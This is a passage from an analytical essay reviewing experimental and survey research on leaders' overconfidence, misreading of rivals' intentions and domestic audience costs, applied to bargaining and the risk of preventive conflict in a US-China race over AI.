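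These samples are much smaller than Friedman's and mostly come from single offices or subjects, but they consist of judgments that analysts made as part of their jobs. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting, without colleagues to consult or classified material. He describes the results as a measure of intuition and acknowledges that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. The choice of questions matters too, because a set with many surprising answers will make anyone look overconfident. This weakens the claim about how large the bias is more than it weakens the findings from the paired questions and the training experiment, which compared groups of officials on the same subjects.

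Both sets of results could be right. Specialists who write for demanding readers may learn to hedge, even if generals and ministers in the same government trust their first impressions. Friedman argues that those impressions still shape later deliberation, and that leaders sometimes deliberate very little, as when the Bush administration gave little thought to what would follow victory in Iraq. Group discussion can correct individual errors, but it can also amplify them if members think alike.

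Miller's finding is the most relevant to AI, because analysts of nuclear proliferation also have to judge a rival's secret technical programme. American analysts got better at this over time, but they could often find out eventually whether a country had built a bomb. A government that sabotages a rival's AI project may never learn whether the project would have been dangerous.

### Leaders and weapons that nobody has tested

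No comparable survey covers heads of government, who make the decisions on which officials advise. The research institute Chatham House cites findings by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz that people who feel powerful, or remember a time when they did, trust their intuition more. This gives some reason to expect leaders to be no better calibrated than their staff.

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that overconfidence is worst in personalist regimes. Their leaders prefer loyal advisers to competent ones and have learned from their rise to power to trust their instincts. Few people around them will understand a new technology, and those who do may be afraid to explain its limits. The argument plausibly combines psychology with research on dictatorships, but McDermott does not compare the accuracy of personalist leaders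 with that of others. Psychologists also have little consistent evidence that people who are overconfident about one task are overconfident about the next, so a leader's past boldness is a weak guide to his judgment of AI.

McDermott connects two further biases with emerging weapons. The first is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take and how much they will cost. Vladimir Putin, for example, expected to win in Ukraine within days. A leader with the same bias would overrate a quick campaign of sabotage against a rival's data centres. But in experiments, people do not make this mistake about other people's projects. In an AI race, each government might therefore underestimate how long its own programme will take while judging its rival's more realistically. Each would then think it was further ahead than it was, which would weaken the motive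 for preventive war.

The second is the illusion of validity, in which people trust a prediction because the story behind it is coherent. In an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, people rated a nuclear war that began with a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than nuclear war from any cause. The first cannot be more likely, because it is only one way for the second to happen. A detailed account of how a rival's AI would break codes, then find submarines and then disarm its enemies could be persuasive for the same reason, although every added step makes the whole account less likely. Reassuring stories can also mislead. McDermott's example is Donald Trump, who said that Chinese exercises around Taiwan in late 2025 did not worry him, citing his great relationship with Xi Jinping.

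McDermott's remedies include asking why one might be wrong, appointing a devil's advocate and practising with checklists before a crisis. Leaders can evade all of these. Jimmy Carter grew tired of his secretary of state's objections to the 1980 hostage rescue in Iran and held the decisive meetings while the secretary was away. McDermott concedes that personalist leaders need such procedures most and are least likely to adopt them.

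Frequent feedback reduces overconfidence more than advice does. Weather forecasters predict rain well because they make many forecasts and soon learn which were wrong. Governments can get some feedback like this about AI, for instance by predicting how the next model will perform on a test. They get almost none about its military value, because no state has fought a war over an AI lead, and secrecy and salesmanship make claims about it hard to check. Both sides could overrate their systems for years without being corrected. For quick, private judgments, the findings on overprecision therefore probably apply at least as strongly to AI as to the topics in Friedman's survey. They are much weaker evidence about decisions that take weeks and pass through several agencies.

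These results also provide no direct evidence about China, since no Chinese officials took part. Friedman found the same bias in every class he surveyed, and non-American participants were only slightly less overconfident than Americans, so Chinese officials probably share it. But their institutions may reward certainty or caution differently. This matters for bargaining because if only one government overrates its chances, its error must be twice as large to rule out a settlement as each government's error would need to be if both overrated their chances equally.

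## Experiments on how a rival's intentions are read

Overconfidence distorts a government's estimate of its odds in a war. Governments can also misjudge what a rival wants, which is easy to do when the rival is building something that could have commercial or military uses.

### The security dilemma and attribution bias

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours, who cannot be sure what the weapons are for. If they arm in response, the first state ends up no safer, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that its severity depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike. When defenders have the advantage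 and the difference is visible, a peaceful state can protect itself without threatening anyone.

The security dilemma can trap even governments that reason perfectly, but psychology can make it worse. Attribution bias leads people to explain a rival's conduct by its character or aims, and their own by circumstances. A government with this bias knows that it is arming out of fear and assumes that its rival knows this too, so when the rival arms in response, the government sees aggression. In October 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was convinced that China could not doubt their peaceful intentions, but Chinese troops attacked them within weeks.

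Attribution bias matters less in the standard account of preventive war than in the security dilemma. Fearon's declining state already assumes that any rival will demand more once it is stronger, so the model is about as suspicious as a biased leader would be. The bias causes a war only if the leader would otherwise have had some trust in the rival. Take the steep decline in the two-period example, where war today is worth 1.3 to A. Suppose A's leader thinks there is a probability q that B will show restraint and let A keep 0.7 of tomorrow's prize, and that otherwise A will get 0.2. Peace is then worth up to

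1 + 0.7q + 0.2(1 - q) = 1.2 + 0.5q.

A can accept peace if q is at least 0.2. If the evidence justifies a q of 0.4 but bias lowers it to 0.1, A attacks. A little trust can therefore prevent a war that the standard model predicts, but attribution bias can reduce trust below the level needed for peace.

### Biases that may favour hawks

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed biases that psychologists had documented over four decades and reported that all of them favoured hawks. They argued that leaders are predisposed to believe hawkish advisers more than dovish ones. They did not conclude that hawks are always wrong, and noted that British hawks had been right about Hitler.

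Later experiments have focused on three hawkish biases. The first is reactive devaluation, in which people value an offer less because a rival made it. In the 1980s, the psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When told that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 44 per cent when told that it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. Ifat Maoz and her colleagues later found that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed Palestinians had written it.

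In the milder version of the two-period example, B must concede at least 0.8 of today's prize to prevent war. If A's leader undervalues anything B offers by 10 per cent, B must concede about 0.89. If he undervalues it by more than 20 per cent, even conceding all of today's prize will not prevent war.

Some discounting is reasonable, however. A rival knows its own interests and is unlikely to propose something that harms them, so when it offers a complicated proposal, that is evidence of a hidden disadvantage for the other side. The participants in these experiments had little time to check the details. A reasonable discount should shrink once experts have examined the terms, and should be close to zero for something as simple as a cash payment.

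The second bias is to assume that somebody who caused harm meant to cause it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he does not care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had harmed it intentionally, but only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally when the effect was good, although his attitude was the same. A government whose policy harms a rival as a side effect should therefore expect the rival to see the harm as deliberate.

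The third is risk-seeking over losses. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble, although the gamble costs them $900 on average. In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

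Critics can reasonably object that whether a list of biases leans toward war or peace depends on who compiles it. People also tend to prefer the status quo, and they often judge harm from action more severely than equal harm from inaction. Both tendencies discourage a leader from starting a war. Loss aversion can too, as it did when it made a settlement more attractive to the leader whose reference point was 0.5. Some leaders have also been too trusting, as Stalin was when he dismissed repeated warnings of a German attack in 1941.

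The evidence for the biases on the list is also uneven. The blog post *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* quotes a 2009 chapter that makes the argument more fully. That chapter relies partly on the wargame about diamonds, which found only a correlation between confidence and attack. Counting biases cannot establish their combined effect, because one strong cautious bias could outweigh several weak hawkish ones. Estimating that effect would require measuring the biases in the same decision.

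### Whether groups and experience correct the errors

Governments usually decide in groups, and defenders of rationalist models have argued that group deliberation may remove individual errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* with three large experiments, one for each of the three biases. They compared people deciding alone with hierarchical groups and with horizontal groups, in which no member was in charge.

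Groups were just as susceptible as individuals to all three biases, and neither group structure significantly reduced them. More diverse groups showed similar bias and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. These results undermine the idea that deliberation alone corrects hawkish errors. Better procedures might still help, since a cabinet has weeks to commission intelligence and hear dissent.

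Groups may even be worse than individuals at learning from a rival's signals. In another large experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025, *Diplomacy by Committee*) found that groups started with significantly higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals and revised them less in response to new information. A costly signal of reassurance might therefore come too late to change an advisory team's first impression.

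*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each participant was in 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Conflictual choices became more likely as hawks dominated the debate, even after allowing for the president's own views. This suggests that advisers' leanings survive discussion and affect the decision. The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because presidents choose their advisers and may call in hawks when a crisis is already serious.

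*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) combined 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and members of the public. It found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide, and that many of the gaps in their political attitudes come from the kinds of people who become elites rather than from expertise. The comparison covers many sorts of decision and few of the people who could order an attack, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that experience protects officials from the mistakes ordinary volunteers make.

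Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that costly signals affected how members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, judged a state's resolve, as bargaining theory predicts. But members differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their political or military experience did.

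Professional incentives can add to the errors of individuals. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy and national-security professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Their views varied noticeably, contrary to claims of a rigid consensus, but many participants complained of "hawkflation" or groupthink. About a quarter of survey respondents reported instances of professional pressure. If people with milder views of China keep quiet, the advice a president hears could be more uniform than his officials' private views.

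### Perspective-taking in China and the United States

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test an obvious remedy for misreading a rival, imagining the situation from its side. Asking people to do this changed their policy preferences significantly, but often towards escalation. Both publics showed thinking consistent with the security dilemma, Chinese respondents more strongly.

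Trying to see things from a rival's perspective can backfire when people think the rival threatens their country's identity or goals. If they consider the rival hostile, they may just imagine its plans in more detail. Seeing that a rival is afraid can also alarm them, because frightened governments sometimes attack.

In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tested other remedies in surveys of both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the two countries' economic ties, nuclear weapons, or the fact that each side's precautions alarm the other. None of these prompts appeared to reduce perceived threat easily. This suggests that reassurance campaigns may struggle, although a short survey prompt is much weaker than years of inspections or trade.

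Perspective-taking has had better results in other studies. Casler and Groves, in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, found that it substantially increased support for an international treaty among American independents and moderate Republicans. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses existing Chinese and American data, reports that it reduced support for escalation. That finding has not been peer reviewed and conflicts with Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's. The effect probably depends on what people already believe about the other country, so an exercise that helps negotiators who have some trust in each other could make those with none less willing to compromise.

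Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, reviews evidence that American observers tend to explain ambiguous behaviour by an actor's stable character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. This should make attribution bias weaker in China. But Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American views may be becoming as negative. A general habit of considering circumstances evidently does not guarantee a charitable reading of a particular rival. Abbe recommends seeking information about the other side's views rather than imagining them, which can reproduce the observer's own assumptions.

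Dislike may also affect how determined a rival appears. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, found that negative feelings towards China predicted higher estimates of its resolve in a crisis about as strongly as beliefs about its military and economic power did. In the bargaining model, a government that thinks its rival is more resolved should offer it more. Chubb suggests that seeing a rival as more resolved may instead entrench opposition to compromise. The finding is a correlation, so people may dislike China partly because they think it will not back down.

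### One data centre, two explanations

None of these experiments used an AI programme as the ambiguous act, so applying their results to AI requires an inference. It is a fairly reasonable one, because AI investment is ambiguous in the way that matters for the security dilemma. A state can use the same chips to run a shopping assistant, design a drug or search an enemy's networks for weaknesses, and it can switch between these uses without any change visible from outside.

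In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. President Trump presented it at the White House. In its announcement, OpenAI promised jobs and economic benefits, as well as American leadership in AI and a strategic capability to protect national security. American and Chinese officials could interpret these facts very differently.

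| Fact | How an American official might explain it | How a suspicious Chinese official might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the investment | Companies expect enormous demand from customers | The United States wants a lead that nobody can reverse |
| The president's role | A politician is taking credit for private investment | The state directs the project |
| The reference to national security | It helps to win permits and political support | It states the real purpose |
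| Controls on chip exports to China | They keep advanced chips from the Chinese military | They stop China from competing |

The Chinese reading is not obviously biased. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that America had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The next month, Washington restricted exports of these chips to China, citing their use in weapons and in human rights abuses. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. American officials could describe the harm to Chinese companies as a side effect, but Knobe's result suggests that Chinese observers would have seen it as intended even without Sullivan's speech. Some also saw the harm as a humiliation.

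American officials face the same problem with Chinese investment. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main goal. Alibaba can explain the spending by growth in its cloud business. An American analyst can answer that China has a declared policy of using civilian technology for military purposes and that a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse the state.

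These ambiguities contribute to a dispute over whether Beijing is racing to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, said China was racing towards AGI. Sceptics point to official Chinese plans that emphasise putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, aimed to bring AI agents and devices into more than 70 per cent of key parts of the economy and society by 2027.

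Each side relies on evidence that the other can explain away. Wu's statement shows that a major Chinese company wanted AGI, but companies also say such things to attract investors and engineers. The AI Plus plan shows what the government was willing to promote in public, which would not include a secret military project. Export controls make the evidence harder to interpret, because if China builds fewer giant data centres than the United States, the reason could be different priorities or a shortage of chips. The public record of 2025 is therefore stronger evidence that some Chinese companies were pursuing AGI than that Beijing had organised a national race for it.

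### When suspicion is sound

A hostile reading can also be correct. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. Military strength and clear resolve are the usual prescription for deterring a greedy state, but they can make an insecure state more dangerous. It is also a mistake to treat a greedy state as merely frightened. *Stabilizing US China Rivalry*, a policy study that brought together American and Chinese scholars, starts from the premise that the rivalry comes from conflicting interests, deep mistrust and each side's belief that the other wants to undermine its power, not from misunderstanding.

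Reading a rival's intentions correctly would not remove every danger either. Quek (2015) found in the laboratory experiments of *Rationalist Experiments on War* that commitment problems sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

Bias and sound inference differ in how much a new fact changes a belief. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that China is seeking military dominance through AI, and then learns that it has built a huge data centre. A state seeking dominance would almost certainly build one, but a state interested only in commerce probably would too, so the official's suspicion should rise only slightly. Attribution bias makes the official underestimate how likely a rival with only commercial aims is to build one, and so become too suspicious.

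| | Careful official | Official with attribution bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state seeking dominance builds it | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a commercial rival builds it | 80% | 30% |
| Suspicion before the news | 25% | 25% |
| Suspicion after the news | 28% | 51% |

In the earlier numerical example of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's security dilemma, a normal government stayed dovish only if it thought the chance of facing a bad rival was at most one third. The careful official's estimate stays below that limit, but a single data centre pushes the biased official's estimate above it.

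If China does not build the data centre, the officials' reactions will show whether their reasoning is consistent. The careful official's suspicion should fall to about 8 per cent. The other official claims that a commercial rival would rarely build one, so his suspicion should fall further, to about 2 per cent. If he instead decides that China must be hiding its data centre or waiting for better chips, he is treating whatever China does as proof of hostility. The political scientist Ole Holsti found a similar pattern in John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, who tended to attribute conciliatory Soviet moves to weakness.

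This test is fair only if the official states beforehand what each action would mean. China may lack chips, and an analyst who already knows this should not be very reassured by the absence of a data centre. Governments could write down such expectations before a rival's next budget or model release, then score them as Friedman scored officials' judgments. Useful predictions would include whether a data centre's owner rents capacity to foreign customers, whether the armed forces sign contracts for that capacity, and whether the owner's researchers stop publishing.

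Another test is to describe the investment without naming the country and ask officials what it is probably for. If their answers change when they learn that the owner is Chinese, they should be able to name the facts about China that justify the change, such as its policy on military use of civilian technology. A large change that nobody can justify suggests bias. Researchers could run the same test on Chinese officials, using an American data centre.

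A government can adopt a hostile policy without holding a biased belief about its rival. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, a government that trusts a bad rival loses 1. If the loss were 3, a normal government would act hawkishly whenever it thought the chance of a bad rival was above about 14 per cent. An official who fears permanent subjection could therefore recommend harsh measures while believing that China is probably peaceful. Better information about China's intentions might not change his advice unless it made hostility seem very unlikely.

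Governments can try to show their intentions through costly signals, but an expensive data centre is a poor signal of peaceful intent, because its owner can recover the money from customers and a state seeking dominance would pay for it too. Admitting foreign inspectors would be more informative, because a state with a secret military project would have more to lose from it. Even then, the other side may not respond as the sender hopes. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three experiments on signals of resolve. Determined players were more likely to pay for a signal, but the players who received it did not yield as the senders expected. If signals of reassurance also fail to produce the response their senders expect, a government that opens its data centres could take the lack of response as a sign of hostility.

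## Survey experiments on whether publics punish leaders who back down

Making a public threat requires little from a leader at first, unlike building an expensive data centre, but he faces a political penalty at home if he backs down. This penalty is called an audience cost. The idea brings voters, party colleagues and generals into the bargaining account without assuming that any of them reasons badly.

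### How a threat ties a leader's hands

Fearon's (1994) *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment, two leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues.

Suppose a leader values war at -0.2 and giving way at 0, so he would give way. He then announces on television that he will use force unless his rival yields, which lowers the value of backing down to -0.3. War is still worth -0.2, so he will now fight if the rival stands firm. The announcement has not strengthened his army or made him want the prize more, but it gives a rival that understands his position a new reason to concede.

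A public threat can also reveal how willing the leader already was to fight. A leader who values war at -0.4 would back down even after making the threat and lose 0.3, so he has good reason to keep quiet unless he thinks the rival will probably give in. A rival that hears a public threat should therefore raise its estimate of the leader's resolve, which partly overcomes the problem that every government claims to be resolute.

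Such threats become dangerous when both leaders make them. In the basic bargaining example, the bargaining range runs from 0.6 to 0.8 of the prize for A. If A's leader has vowed not to compromise and would lose 0.15 at home for doing so, he needs at least 0.75. That leaves only settlements between 0.75 and 0.8, all of them good for A. If B's leader has made a similar vow, B will let A have no more than 0.65, and no settlement satisfies both.

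Wars in Fearon's model start through "lock-in", in which each side escalates until both prefer fighting to backing down (Trager and Vavreck 2011, *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*). Once a crisis is under way, the ability to generate further audience costs, not relative power, predicts which side will concede. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage here because their leaders answer to voters.

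### The selection problem

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out that checking whether leaders who back down lose popularity or office is a misleading test of public punishment, because leaders avoid threats that would be politically damaging to abandon. Suppose half of all leaders would lose 30 points of approval for an empty threat and the other half would lose 2. Most empty threats will come from the second group, so a historian will find an average loss close to 2, even though the prospect of losing 30 restrained many leaders.

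In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) thought scholars had carried this argument too far. The theory requires leaders to run a real risk of punishment, and some do fail to carry out their threats, so the consequences should sometimes be visible. Researchers tried to avoid the problem by testing statistically whether democracies win more crises than dictatorships. But democracies might win because they choose their targets more carefully, or because their open politics makes their intentions easier to read. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser also found that the databases used in these studies contain mostly disputes in which no leader made a relevant threat.

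*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates audience costs from real disputes, using a model in which states look ahead. In the model, a state may accept a large audience cost today if it expects the peace that follows to last. Higher audience costs encourage a state to start disputes but deter its opponents from doing so, so they do not simply make conflict more or less common.

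### Experiments on the American public

An experiment removes the selection problem because the researcher, rather than the leader, decides who backs down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, set the pattern by having some survey respondents read about a president who stays out of a foreign crisis, and others about one who threatens force and then does nothing. The difference in approval between the two groups is the audience cost. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. They increased with escalation and were higher if the president withdrew after fighting had begun, but adding a display of force to a verbal threat made no difference. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence.

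But a president who has already made a threat can no longer choose to stay out. He has to compare backing down with going to war, and Tomz had not measured how the public would react to war. Trager and Vavreck did so in an October 2008 survey of 2,500 Americans. In the survey's scenario, a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour, and each respondent read one version of what followed.

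| What the president does | Approve |
|---|---|
| Stays out, and the neighbour falls | 35% |
| Threatens force, then backs down | 24% |
| Threatens force, fights for a year and fails, with over 4,000 American deaths | 40% |
| Threatens force, fights for a year and succeeds, with the same deaths | 55% |

A president who cared only about approval would therefore fight a war he was certain to lose rather than back down from his threat. This is the strongest experimental evidence that lock-in is possible. In the table, a lost war is also more popular than staying out, but that difference was not statistically significant. Respondents read about the deaths in a single sentence, whereas a real war would bring months of funerals and opposition speeches.

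The president's wording also mattered. In an earlier experiment with 10,400 people, 40 per cent approved of a president who stayed out. Approval fell to 25 per cent if he had first said that the United States would not tolerate the invasion, and to 16 per cent if he had said that the US military would protect the smaller country. A leader can thus raise his audience cost before any fighting by making a more specific threat.

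It is less clear whether a president can reduce the penalty after backing down. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, some presidents explained that force was not in the national interest and that diplomacy would do instead, but the penalty did not shrink. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that it shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information. The two results may be compatible, because new information explains why a sensible threat became a bad idea, while a plain appeal to the national interest leaves voters wondering why he made the threat at all.

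The penalty for war also depended on the president's party. When the war failed, 53 per cent disapproved of a Republican president and 34 per cent of a Democratic one. Trager and Vavreck suggest that voters expect Republicans to be more willing to use force, and so find a Democrat's decision to fight more convincing. Independent voters judged Democratic presidents who stayed out much more harshly than Republican presidents who did, but fewer than 50 independents read about that outcome.

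### What the respondents dislike

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that Tomz's comparison mixes two reactions. Some people punish a leader for being inconsistent, and others punish him for threatening force in the first place, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. Only the first reaction gives him a reason to carry out the threat. Suppose that 10 of the 24 points the president lost over a specific threat came from people who disliked the threat itself. Going to war would not recover those points, so only the other 14 depend on whether he follows through.

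This objection largely does not apply to the comparison between the president who backed down and the one who went to war. Both had made the same threat, so dislike of the threat alone cannot explain the 16-point gap between them.

Fearon's followers often assume that citizens disapprove of leaders who back down because those citizens want to protect their country's reputation. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) questions the evidence for this and argues that the scenarios in earlier surveys did not separate different mechanisms. Duck of Minerva's blog post *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes a placebo test in support of this criticism. It suggests that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians whatever the subject, so a survey that highlights a broken threat is bound to find disapproval.

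This weakens the claim that voters are guarding the nation's credibility, but the leader loses support whatever the voters' motive. The more serious doubt is whether the loss is as large outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard thought that the survey format draws attention to the gap between words and deeds in a way that news coverage often does not. A voter who would rate a president lower in a survey may care more about prices, or may have forgotten the episode by the next election.

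### China, target publics and politicians

Like voters, the insiders who restrain some dictators can impose audience costs, and Jessica Weeks argued that most kinds of autocracy can generate costs as high as a democracy's. Ordinary citizens in autocracies also seem to react to what their leaders threaten. In two survey experiments in China, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) found that people disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. A Chinese leader may therefore gain at home from tough language if he avoids saying exactly what he will do.

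An audience cost can affect a crisis only if the rival knows about it. Fearon's motivating example was John F. Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba in 1962, yet historians have found little sign that Nikita Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested whether people in a rival country perceive these costs, using a sample of 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Participants read about a country that objects to an American military base in a neighbouring state. In some versions its leader threatens to remove the base by force and then does nothing, and in others he makes no threat. Participants then predicted how the leader's own people would judge him.

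The share of American participants who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points for democracies and 30.0 for dictatorships, a difference that was not statistically significant. Threats also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 points for democracies and 23.7 for dictatorships. Participants did not find democracies' threats more credible, even though voters could remove their leaders.

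The experiment shows that people can work out, when asked in a survey, that a foreign leader would be punished for an empty threat, but not that officials think of this unprompted during a crisis. The increase in perceived danger is also weak evidence for audience costs, because a threat of attack would make an attack seem more likely even if nobody could punish the leader for backing down.

Studies of politicians fill part of this gap. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that members of the Israeli Knesset were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and expected serious political consequences for defying public opinion. An experiment on members of the British parliament also found that public opinion affected their preferences. These results suggest that politicians fear voters, but they concern public support for force rather than punishment for backing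 down from a threat. Takei and colleagues report that experimental findings about how Americans judge a foreign state's resolve largely held for Knesset members too. Elite samples are usually small, so these studies could easily miss a modest effect.

### The historical objection

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no example of the clearest possible case, in which a public that opposed military action still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat it had never liked.

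One reason is that leaders rarely make threats that bind them. They prefer warnings of "grave consequences", which leave the time, place and method open, because they want to learn how far a rival will go before they commit themselves. Afterwards they can claim that the rival's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that they have responded in some milder way. When leaders do issue a clear ultimatum, they almost always do so because they have already decided to fight.

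Voters also seem to care more about the policy than about consistency. In the 1898 Fashoda crisis between Britain and France, the British public was furious about the French advance on the Nile before Lord Salisbury's government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence. Hardliners in the cabinet were also already pressing Salisbury, who was inclined to be more flexible. A retreat would have lost him support even if he had threatened nothing, although Schultz had treated the publication as a possible example of a government tying its hands.

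The experiments still show that an empty threat carries a penalty when everyone notices it, but the objection suggests that leaders can usually limit how many people notice. Where audience costs did appear in Snyder and Borghard's cases, they were a secondary influence, and the public was already hawkish. The selection problem also affects this evidence to some degree, since a leader may keep his threats vague because he fears punishment for backing down from a specific one.

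### Why audience costs are a rationalist mechanism

Audience costs relax the unitary-actor assumption by dividing the state into a leader and an audience with different interests, but both can still be perfectly rational. The audience changes the value of retreat to the leader, who then chooses whatever is best for him. A leader's other private stakes in war also relax the unitary-actor assumption without requiring anyone to be irrational.

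Schultz asked why rational voters would punish a leader for bluffing, since bluffing can be a good strategy. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, answer with a model of citizens who care only about the outcome, not about consistency. A leader privately learns his country's chance of winning a war and decides whether to start a crisis. The foreign state then offers a settlement or fights. Citizens decide how likely the leader is to stay in office if he leaves things alone, settles or goes to war.

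Suppose the foreign state expects the leader to start a crisis only when his chance of winning is at least 0.6. It will make generous offers to avoid war. A leader whose chance is only 0.3 will then want to start a crisis too, to get the same offers, and the foreign state will stop making them. Citizens can prevent this by being less likely to keep a leader in office if he starts a crisis and backs down than if he leaves the status quo alone. Ashworth and Ramsay found that this penalty is always part of the best strategy for citizens.

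Whether citizens should also prefer a leader who fights to one who settles depends on how much harm a war would do. If the harm would be small, they do best to reward settling more than fighting, because a leader who bears only part of the harm is too willing to fight. If it would be great, punishing settlement strengthens the leader's bargaining position, and in the model no war follows. Rational voters would therefore not always make fighting the safer choice for a president, which is the incentive Trager and Vavreck measured. But a rational president would respond to that incentive even if voters created it only because broken promises irritate them.

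### Threats and vows about AI

None of the experiments above involved a threat over an AI programme. In the experiments that described a threat, leaders promised to defend a country or remove a military base, and the public could see whether they had done it. If a leader threatened to stop a rival's AI project, the public would often find it harder to tell whether the leader had followed through.

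Secrecy weakens audience costs most directly. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum 2010) argues that audience costs depend on a free press, because citizens otherwise have no reliable way to learn whether a foreign policy succeeded. If a leader privately threatens to sabotage a rival's training run, he can drop the threat without voters knowing, so the rival has less reason to believe him. Announcing the threat would make it more credible, but it would also give the rival time to protect its data centres and make a later denial of the sabotage implausible.

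Voters may punish a leader for backing down even if he secretly carried out his public threat. Suppose a president vows to stop a rival's project and hackers quietly cripple it. Voters see no response, so he has a reason to reveal the operation or escalate with a more visible one. If voters would believe a hint that the hackers succeeded, he may be able to avoid punishment without escalating, even if the hackers failed or he never sent them.

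Red lines on a model's capabilities are also hard to enforce through public opinion. A leader who has said he will not tolerate a "dangerous" system can later deny that the rival's system is dangerous. Trager and Vavreck's results suggest that voters would punish him less for abandoning such a vague warning than a specific one. He would find it harder to back away from a line that outsiders can check, such as the construction of a data centre above a stated size or the expulsion of inspectors. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, adds that citizens learn about the quality of a policy from the media and from what government and opposition tell them. Voters could therefore punish a leader for ignoring a capability red line if an opposition party persuaded them that the rival had crossed it.

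Public vows to stay ahead in AI, such as the American policy of sustaining dominance and China's target for 2030, are weaker signals of a willingness to fight. They promise a result but not the use of force, and a leader can try to keep them by spending money or by choosing a measure on which his country still leads. A rival should not infer from such a vow that the leader would attack if his country fell behind. The vow could still obstruct an agreement, because if the leader would lose 0.15 at home for accepting parity, a rival has to offer him that much more. If both leaders have made similar vows, there could be no settlement that both would accept. This effect should be strongest where the public already wants its country to lead, since voters who don't care about the race have little reason to punish a leader for accepting parity.

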